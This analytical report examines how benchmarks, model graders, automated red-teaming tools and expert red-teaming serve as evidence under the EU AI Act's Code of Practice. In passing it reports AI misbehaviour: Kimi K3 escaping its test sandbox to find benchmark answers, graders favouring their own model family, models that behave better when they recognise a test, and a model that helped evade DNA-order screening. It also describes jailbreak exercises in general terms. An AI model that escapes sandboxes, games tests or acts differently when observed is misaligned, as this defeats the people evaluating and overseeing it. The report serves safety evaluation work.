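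Government bodies have also begun to document how to run automated benchmarks. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

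*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has wider international backing. The network has ten members, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The document recommends that outside evaluators define what they want to measure, inspect the questions, start with small trial runs, and keep full logs with the model version and settings. It covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It excludes red-teaming, agentic tests, expert assessments of professional skill, propensity tests (which measure how a model tends to behave) and human uplift studies.

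That choice is some evidence that benchmarks are the most mature of these methods, since ten governments and institutions agreed on a procedure for them first. But the network says it started there because new outside evaluators will probably begin with automated tests. It also refers readers to existing guidance on agentic tests and uplift studies, so those methods have written protocols too. The document does not cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results, so the network's members could agree on every step and still disagree about whether a score of 70% is dangerous.

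Following the procedure can also make a result less precise. The International Network warns evaluators not to adjust prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for that score. With a 200-question benchmark, that leaves 40 to 60 questions, and the standard error for a score of 70% rises from about 3 percentage points to between 6 and 7. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to write more questions.

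### Saturation and contamination

In its January notice, NIST described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" and asked the public which of its draft practices were already established. This is compatible with near-universal use of benchmarks, because some developers may run them poorly.

The most obvious technical weakness is saturation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and several Chinese models. They all scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but their scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. A developer that looked only at MMLU-Pro would have missed these large differences in a dangerous skill.

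Contamination is harder to detect from the scores. It happens when benchmark questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall a solution without working it out. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report as confirming that GPT-4 was trained on data from two mathematics benchmarks.

A model can also find the answers during the test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, escaped its isolated test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online. The International Network recommends that evaluators cut off internet access and read the logs for signs of cheating, but neither step removes answers the model learned in training.

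Keeping test questions secret is a better defence, though it makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance, beginning with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

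A new, secret and difficult benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed articles from leading research conferences on 445 language-model benchmarks, with 29 experts answering a standard set of questions about each article. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

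One of their examples is a mathematics exam that does not allow calculators. Exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on the exam does not predict how well it will perform on larger numbers. A biology benchmark drawn from university exams could mislead in a similar way if the exams skip the practical problems that stop most people from growing a pathogen.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same article averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only academic benchmarks published up to 2024, not the private tests that developers build to measure dangerous abilities.

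In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly did, but they agreed about as well with tests of other capabilities. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly.

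The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, does not separate bias from poor reasoning. In one question, a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Models' rankings on this score were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias.

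A concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Even so, if two tests of the same risk rank models differently, a developer whose model passes one learns little about how it would do on the other, and could report whichever result looks better.

### How much of the Code's risks benchmarks cover

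Prandi and colleagues examined how many questions in popular benchmarks concern the risks named in the Code. They chose five established benchmarks, including MMLU and BBQ, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six contain 194,955 questions. The researchers took 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies from the Code and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with any that applied. They then grouped the labels under the Code's four main dangers.

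| Danger | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

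Even these low figures overstate coverage. Most of the questions under manipulation test whether a model gets facts wrong or shows bias, and only 642, or 0.3% of the total, test manipulation directly. Of the 844 questions linked to loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. No question tests whether a model can copy itself or carry out AI research.

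The researchers checked the labelling against expert labels for 597 questions and found good agreement (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale like the one above). This check provides little evidence about the rarest categories. If only 17 questions in the whole collection concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check cannot measure how often the labelling model overlooks such questions.

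The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues picked general tests that developers commonly report and left out specialised ones such as SecureBio's biology tests, although their own review had found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Their results therefore support the limited conclusion that a provider cannot demonstrate compliance with scores on general benchmarks alone. They don't show that public benchmarks ignore hacking or biology altogether. CyberGym, for example, tests hacking.

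### A hacking test as safety evidence

Moonshot's October release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the value and limits of a specialised benchmark. The company planned to publish the model's weights, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. It then measured the effect with an in-house test. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

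Constantin reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test may have only 21 tasks, although a multiple such as 42 would also fit.

Removing the material reduced the number of tasks the model solved by only two, out of 21. If the versions differed on only those two tasks, chance would favour the unfiltered version on both one time in four. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 since Kimi K3 is much too large to be due to chance. The test is therefore good evidence that Moonshot's models became much better at hacking, but weak evidence that filtering the data made the new one safer.

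The scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32%, almost the same as on Moonshot's test. But ExploitBench also measures progress towards an attack, and Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running its own code, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On Moonshot's test, Kimi K3 reached that stage in a third of the tasks. The targets, hints and number of attempts may explain the difference, but a reader who saw only one result could badly misjudge the model.

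The two institutes reported a wider margin of uncertainty for Kimi K3 because their overall estimate of its hacking ability was based on a single benchmark. They also had it attack a simulated corporate network, a much longer task. Moonshot argued that its new model remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this comparison because it depends on the company's private test.

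### Placement and the resulting duty

The four views largely agree about benchmarking as a technique and disagree more about individual benchmarks.

| View | Benchmarking as a technique | A particular benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Industry adoption decides | Established practice | Established only if most providers run it for the risk in question |
| Independent validation decides | Proven, and useful for screening | State of the art for a specific version, risk and level of ability, while it still separates models |
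| Developers must use research-stage methods | Necessary but never sufficient | New tests count before anyone has fully validated them |
| No method is mature | Accepted, but weak evidence of danger or safety | At most the best available, and a low score does not prove safety |

The second row seems the most useful for a regulator. MMLU's popularity should not count for much, because the benchmark has little bearing on systemic risk. CyberGym has a much better claim to be state of the art for one part of cyber risk, though it could lose that status as models improve.

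Signatories to the Code can probably rely on benchmarks alone for the lighter tests between full assessments. In a full assessment, they can use benchmarks as part of their evidence, but each risk needs a benchmark that suits it and is still hard enough for the model. Where none exists, they must use another method. They must also carry out open-ended testing, which a fixed set of questions cannot provide.

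Benchmark saturation matters most when a signatory claims that its new model is similarly safe to an older one, because a more dangerous model could get the same score and go without external evaluation for that risk.

A provider should keep some questions private, repeat the run, report the uncertainty and record the exact settings, whichever benchmark it chooses. A provider that has not signed the Code can also cite the International Network's procedure as evidence that its protocol is "standardised", as Article 55 requires. Now that this procedure is public and has the EU's backing, providers will struggle to excuse a careless benchmark run by arguing that the field has no agreed method.

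## Model-graded scoring and automated red-teaming

Developers increasingly use a second AI model for judgements they cannot reduce to fixed scoring rules, such as whether a page of advice would help someone grow a pathogen, or whether a model misled a user over twenty messages. The second model can act as a model grader, scoring answers to questions that people wrote. It can also carry out automated red-teaming, inventing test situations and trying to draw bad behaviour out of the model being tested. Developers can use either technique without the other, and the evidence for them differs.

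### How a model grader works

The evaluator first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score, then combines it in a prompt with the question, the answer and instructions for the grading model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had models grade medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other criteria. Its instructions were to act as an expert US physician, score each answer independently and not guess which model had written it. The study also shuffled the answers and hid the models' names.

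To validate the grader, the evaluator has human experts score a sample of the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares the two sets of results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises this. Changing the rubric, the prompt or the grader's version can alter the verdicts, so the evaluator should repeat the check after any such change.

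### How 94% agreement can hide a poor grader

Suppose experts and a grader both label 1,000 answers, of which the experts consider 50 harmful.

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Grader: harmless | 40 | 930 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 answers, or 94%, but the grader misses 40 of the 50 harmful ones. A grader that called every answer harmless would score higher, at 95%.

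Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The experts label 5% of answers harmful and the grader labels 3% harmful. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on "harmful" for 0.15% of answers (0.05 × 0.03) and on "harmless" for 92.15% (0.95 × 0.97), or 92.3% in total. They actually agree on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the useless grader gets, is no better than chance.

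Evaluators should report recall (the share of harmful answers that the grader catches) and precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) as well as kappa, because a low kappa does not show which mistakes a grader makes. In the example above, recall is 20% and precision 33%. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI mental-health counselling, the grader agreed with experts on 78–87% of responses, with a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39, but it caught 92–95% of the harmful responses. These figures imply that most of the sample was harmful and that the grader had more trouble recognising harmless responses.

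Validation samples are often too small to measure recall when harm is rare. If 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about five. A grader that catches all five could still be missing 45% of harmful answers overall (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 harmful answers (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Evaluators can add known harmful answers to the sample, but overall agreement on that sample will not be a valid estimate of agreement on the normal mix of answers.

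### Agreement with experts

Model graders do best when the rubric leaves little to interpret. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an answer matched a written summary of the expected unsafe answer. On 100 examples, its agreement with two human annotators had a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.94 between the annotators themselves.

Kappa is lower for judgements about how harmful an answer is, but human annotators disagree about those too. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between graders and people on models' final responses, compared with 0.68 between the people themselves. On whether a model had complied with a harmful request, *MUSE* (2026) reports 0.61 between its grader and people, and 0.56 between people. That grader found 94% of the compliant answers, but only 58% of the answers it labelled compliant were, so an evaluator who relied on it would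 count too many successful attacks.

A grader with a good average can also be unreliable on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Average kappa ranged from 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. A provider therefore cannot assume that a grader validated on one danger will work on another.

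Sometimes a grader returns no verdict. This happened with 5% of the 6,920 responses in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the analysis counted them as not matching the unsafe answer. This could undercount unsafe responses, because a grader may refuse to score the most dangerous material. Petri, an auditing tool described below, records a grader's refusal as a missing value, according to the version history from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that maintains it.

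### Bias towards a grader's own family

Developers often have a strong model of their own available as a grader, but it may favour answers from related models. Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, the gap can't be explained by some models writing better answers. All eight models showed the bias, with or without a rubric.

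*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect between different models of the same family. In four older open-weight families, support for an answer was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. The order of the answers mattered more, and swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

Other results are less consistent. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down and three showed no clear bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of graders being lenient towards their own family. Its grading task is closer to a safety evaluator's, which is to spot harm rather than rank answers by quality. A provider cannot know in advance which way its grader leans, so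 it should measure the bias or use graders from several developers. A mixed panel only partly solves the problem, because its make-up also affects results. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced between families.

### How automated red-teaming works

Anthropic released Petri, the best-documented public tool for automated auditing, in October 2025. It handed development to Meridian Labs in May 2026, when version 3.0 appeared, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a loop with three models:

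1. The evaluator picks a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore. Petri comes with more than 170.
2. An auditor model invents a user, writes the background instructions for the target (the model under test) and simulates any software tools that the target tries to use.
3. The auditor and the target converse, by default for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
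4. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, and cites the messages that support each score.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The evaluator describes the behaviour, for example self-preservation, and a model writes the scenarios and the rubric. The current version then runs them through Petri's auditor and judge, as Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains. Meridian Labs' add-on *Petri Dish* tests a model inside real coding products such as Claude Code, with their own instructions and tools. This helps with external validity, which the Code requires, because the auditor no longer has to invent the target's working environment.

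### Reproducibility and the choice of models

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) checked the original version of *Bloom* against known answers. For each of ten odd traits, they compared a model instructed to show the trait with the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the model without the instruction also showed at a high rate.

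They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation between human scores and the judge's was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both figures may overstate the agreement, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions to correct these models' mistakes. The figures are for the 2025 version, so a provider that uses the current version with a newer judge needs its own check.

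Repeated runs mostly gave similar overall rates. When judges scored the same transcript five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably, though even consistent scores can be wrong. Changing the auditor, the model that conducts the conversation, had a larger effect. One planted trait raised the score by about 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about 6 points with other models. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by choosing a weak auditor, whether deliberately or not.

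Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced dependence on any single model by running 181 seeds with two auditors and having three judges score each transcript, producing 1,086 scores per target. These scores are far from independent, since they all come from the same 181 seeds. Anthropic adds that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behaviour. This limits their use under the Code, which asks signatories to define measurable risk levels. A limit such as "deceives users in fewer than 1% of conversations" would mean little unless the seeds resembled real use.

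### What automated and human testers find

According to the literature summary in *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025), people are better at inventing new kinds of attack and using specialist knowledge, while automated methods give far broader coverage. The two are hard to compare because, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out, human attackers range from experts to beginners, and automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts. If a machine succeeds 100 times in 10,000 attempts and a team of experts 10 times in 200, the experts have the higher success rate (5% against 1%), but the machine has found ten times as many successful attacks. Neither figure shows whether they found the same weaknesses.

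There is better evidence that automated testers struggle with unfamiliar goals. The attacker model in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 34% for an untrained model. On new kinds of goal, it succeeded only 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. Its successful attacks were also slightly less varied than the untrained model's. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

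This weakness is avoidable. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that searches explicitly for variety and kept finding new vulnerabilities after simpler methods had stopped. But if a provider reports only a success rate, readers cannot tell how many different weaknesses its tool found.

### Whether automated testing satisfies the adversarial-testing duty

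Article 55 of the AI Act does not require a human to conduct the adversarial testing. The explanation on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page mentions "internal or independent external testing", which concerns who is responsible for the test. The Act's documentation rules, quoted in CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, give red-teaming only as an example of adversarial testing. A provider can therefore argue that a well-documented automated audit fulfils this part of the duty if the audit reflects the state of the art and addresses the relevant systemic risks.

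The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes that argument harder for signatories. It lists automated evaluations as an example of the lighter tests between full assessments. A signatory can also use them in a full assessment, but Appendix 3 then requires the signatory to draw out the model's abilities as skilfully as likely misusers could. For biological weapons or sophisticated hacking, a provider would need evidence that its automated auditor can match a capable attacker and that its grader can recognise a dangerous answer. Few published results come close to showing this, so providers probably have to supplement automated testing with expert red-teaming for those risks.

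The case for automated testing is much stronger for loss of control. In many of the relevant scenarios, a model deceives its users or resists oversight with no attacker involved, so automated tests have less human skill to match. The main difficulty is making the situations convincing, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Although an independent nonprofit now maintains Petri, a signatory that runs the tool itself has done internal testing, which does not replace testing by an independent evaluator.

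### Placement and what providers have to do

Model grading can be called established practice if "established" describes the general technique. It is widely used, and the International Network notes that automated evaluations often use a language model as the grader. Studies have also found graders that agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But a particular grader still has to be checked for the rubric and danger in question, because an unchecked grader cannot meet the Code's standard of internal validity, however many companies use it.

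Automated red-teaming is less widespread but has worked in practice. Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has made the tool a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. The "Unclear" entry for Claude Opus 4.7 in the adoption matrix should therefore probably be "Run", but even then only two of the nine developers would have a confirmed "Run" for model-graded or automated tests.

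| View | Model graders | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Industry adoption decides | Probably established practice, though few developers disclose enough to confirm it | Not shown to be established practice |
| Independent validation decides | State of the art where experts have checked the grader on the same rubric and risk | State of the art for comparing models' tendencies, unproven as a substitute for expert attackers |
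| Developers must use research-stage methods | Required, with the newest checks for bias | Required, including experimental searches for new kinds of attack |
| No method is mature | Acceptable only with human review | Useful for finding failures, but a clean result proves little |

The validation view fits the evidence best. A signatory may use a grader in a full assessment, but should validate it on enough harmful examples, publish its recall and precision, and have people review the doubtful verdicts. For loss of control, the signatory should run an automated audit or use an equally advanced method. To make the audit "standardised" in the sense of Article 55, any provider should record the seeds, the settings and the exact versions of the auditor and judge.

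Signatories must also explain to the AI Office how they scored each relevant evaluation and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples would seldom expose a bad grader. In the example with 1,000 answers, the grader missed 40 harmful ones, so five random samples would include at least one of them about 18% of the time (1 − 0.96⁵). The office can ask for more samples, but it would learn more from the table of agreements and errors used to validate the grader.

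## Expert red-teaming

Adversarial testing is the only method that Article 55 of the AI Act names. Specialists still do the parts that automated testers handle worst, such as inventing new kinds of attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report expert red-teaming of their flagship models. But one exercise might involve three virologists for a week and another a hundred hackers for three months, and there is no common protocol to make their results comparable.

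### How an exercise works

The organisers start with a threat model, which describes the attacker's aims, skills and resources. They need different testers for a novice who wants to grow a pathogen than for a criminal gang that wants to break into a bank. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already have to write scenarios for each systemic risk, and these can serve as a first draft of the threat model.

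Next, the organisers recruit people who can imitate that attacker. Knowing about viruses and knowing how to get round a model's safeguards are separate skills, so a team may need both kinds of expert. Companies also bring in outside experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts, who could, for instance, test a model in languages its developers don't speak.

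The testers' access affects what they can find. They face the same obstacles as a real attacker when they use the public product. If the safeguards are turned off, they can see how much help the model would give someone who got past those safeguards. Internal documents help testers find weak points faster, but a real attacker would rarely have them.

Everyone should also agree in advance on what counts as a finding, as Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. This matters especially in hacking, where the same code can protect a network or break into one. They score the user's request and the model's response separately, then judge severity from both scores. A malicious request that produces a working attack tool is more serious than one that produces nothing useful. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so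 a developer cannot do well by blocking everything.

After a developer fixes a flaw, someone needs to try the attack again. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it reproduces reported jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), mitigates them and retests. According to its system card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, it also checked that model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Protection can weaken from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's report that these two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so the company had to adjust when they refuse high-risk requests.

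### Three exercises compared

Three exercises on biological risk, all involving OpenAI's systems, show how much the design of red-teaming can vary. OpenAI describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the company's biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an outside organisation's assessment of a new flagship model. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) summarises a public competition with a $25,000 prize.

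| | UK AISI | SecureBio | Public competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | OpenAI's biological safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, before release | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app, after release |
| Testers | Government specialists in red-teaming and biosecurity | In-house virology experts, who worked alongside automated benchmarks | Applicants with experience in red-teaming, security or biosecurity |
| Access | Prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models | Versions with full, partial and no biological safeguards | The app only |
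| Success criterion | A universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many harmful requests | No single criterion: the experts examined what the model knew and which high-risk questions it would answer | One prompt that gets past the safeguards on all five test questions without triggering moderation |

A failed attack would mean something different in each exercise. If UK AISI's team had found nothing, that would have been reassuring, because the team had far more help than a real attacker. A competitor's failure would be weaker evidence, since someone with inside knowledge might still succeed. SecureBio could find a problem without any jailbreak.

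The exercises also differ in length. The competition ran for 13 weeks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. Those 15 weekdays are fewer than the 20 business days that the Code gives as appropriate for most evaluations, although SecureBio could reuse tests it had already built.

Calendar time is a poor guide to effort, however. Fifteen weekdays could mean 15 days of expert work or 150, depending on how many virologists took part and whether they worked full time. The public descriptions give the testers' expertise but not their number. Even a headcount can mislead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before that model's release, but they reported on real uses rather than red-teaming the model.

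Comparison is easier when one team tests several models. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is a promising common measure because it means the same thing for every model. But a more skilled team might have jailbroken the same models for less, so estimates from different teams would not be directly comparable.

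### What experts add to fixed tests

The argument for treating expert red-teaming as state of the art is that people can follow up on unexpected results. UK AISI's testers used what they learned about the design of OpenAI's safeguards to create new attacks, which is not possible with a fixed set of questions. Specialists are also an obvious choice for the open-ended testing that the Code requires.

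SecureBio's assessment supports this argument less clearly than one might expect, because its most important finding came from a fixed benchmark, which asks the model to help evade the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, so the same benchmark also confirmed the repair. But SecureBio also noticed that the model sometimes swapped the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which a refusal rate alone would not have shown.

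OpenAI still seems to see value in human testers. It brought in human experts and external testers for GPT-5.6, even though it also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This doesn't prove that the experts found flaws that the automated search missed. To show that, a developer would have to publish which flaws each method found.

### What a clean result proves

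A red-teaming finding is strong evidence regardless of who makes it, because if a second person can reproduce a jailbreak, the weakness exists. It is much harder to interpret the result when red-teamers find nothing.

Let p be the chance that one expert finds a serious flaw in one day of testing. If the days are independent, the chance of finding none in n tester-days is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given value of p with 95% confidence, this chance must fall below 5%, which takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) tester-days without a serious finding, or roughly 3/p.

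| Daily chance of a finding to rule out | Clean tester-days needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Five experts who each work for 15 days provide 75 tester-days. If they find nothing, the chance that one tester finds a flaw in a day (p) is probably below 4%, but it could easily be 1%. At that rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 equally skilled attackers finds a flaw on the first day (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To rule out a 0.1% daily chance, a team of ten would have to work for more than a year without finding anything.

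The calculation also assumes that all testers are equally likely to succeed. Suppose that only one expert in five has the background to spot a particular flaw, and that such a person finds it with a 25% chance each day. The average is still 5% per tester-day. Sixty experts working one day each would miss the flaw about 5% of the time, while three experts working 20 days each would miss it 51% of the time, because there is a good chance none of them has the right background. Real testers need time to learn a system, so one-day visits would be less effective than this suggests. Still, a report that gives only total hours leaves out how many experts shared them, which affects the chance of finding a flaw.

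Changes to the model also reduce the value of earlier testing. SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra a week before its final report. Days of testing that found no problems in an older version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave the same way.

Evaluators can learn more about the flaws an exercise missed when it finds several than when it finds none. The Code generally requires both internal and external testing, so most signatories will have two teams whose results they can compare. Suppose the internal team finds 12 flaws and the external team finds 10, including six that the internal team also found. The external team found half of the internal team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws that exist, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to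 estimate animal populations. It works only if the teams don't share their findings, and it tends to underestimate the total because both teams find the easy flaws.

### The state of standards work

The most relevant standard, TS 42119-7 on AI red-teaming, is still in preparation. ISO/IEC, the partnership of two international standards bodies, registered the project in April 2025. It would standardise terms and how testers identify risks and types of attack, plan and conduct an exercise, and document and report findings. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still lists it as an approved work item.

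A companion project, TS 42119-8, covers the quality of systems that generate text, and its methods include red-teaming. According to ISO/IEC, a working group has prepared a draft. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore presented the proposal in April as a way to make the results of benchmarks and red-teaming more consistent and comparable. The project also covers how to analyse and interpret results, so it could do more for comparability than TS 42119-7, but it builds on that specification, which is unfinished.

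Other organisations have moved faster. In October, the software-security organisation OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which has eight phases, from planning to remediation, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio helped to develop and has adopted, sets expectations for outside assessments, including sufficient access and resources. The Frontier Model Forum has reported how its member companies use outside assessors to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement their own expertise. That report could help standardise the role of outside assessors, but it describes industry practice and is not a test protocol.

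NIST's draft benchmark guidance deals with automated tests. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts NIST's broader risk-management framework for developers of advanced models and includes red-teaming among its minimum expectations. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published a red-teaming standard for general-purpose models, so no standard yet gives providers a presumption of conformity for this work.

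### Standardising the process instead of the attacks

None of these texts appears to prescribe a fixed list of attacks, and there are good reasons to avoid one. Developers could train their models to resist the listed attacks while leaving them vulnerable to others. Publishing the list would also help criminals. In a post that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methodology clearly but withhold sensitive details such as jailbreak techniques.

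Article 55 fits this approach if a standardised protocol is simply a written procedure that others can repeat. The article also requires providers to document their adversarial testing, and this documentation would add little if every exercise used the same attacks. Besides the number of testers and hours, a provider could standardise the threat model, the testers' qualifications and access, the definition of a finding, the severity scale and the retest.

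Two teams could still follow the same procedure and get different results because one was more talented, so a standard process makes reports comparable but results only partly comparable. To help with this, organisers could plant flaws in a practice model, give it to every team, and publish the share each team finds. A clean result from a team that found nine out of ten planted flaws would deserve more trust than one from a team that found three. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure, and the organisers would need to replace them regularly.

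### Placement and the resulting duty

| View | Placement of expert red-teaming | What a provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Industry adoption decides | Established practice among the leading developers, but not confirmed at most of the nine in the index | Run an exercise similar to its competitors' |
| Independent validation decides | State of the art for finding flaws, but not for proving that none exist | Document the testers, hours and access, and have someone else reproduce the findings |
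| Developers must use research-stage methods | Necessary but insufficient | Add experimental estimates of what the testers missed |
| No method is mature | Useful when it finds something | Give a clean result little weight |

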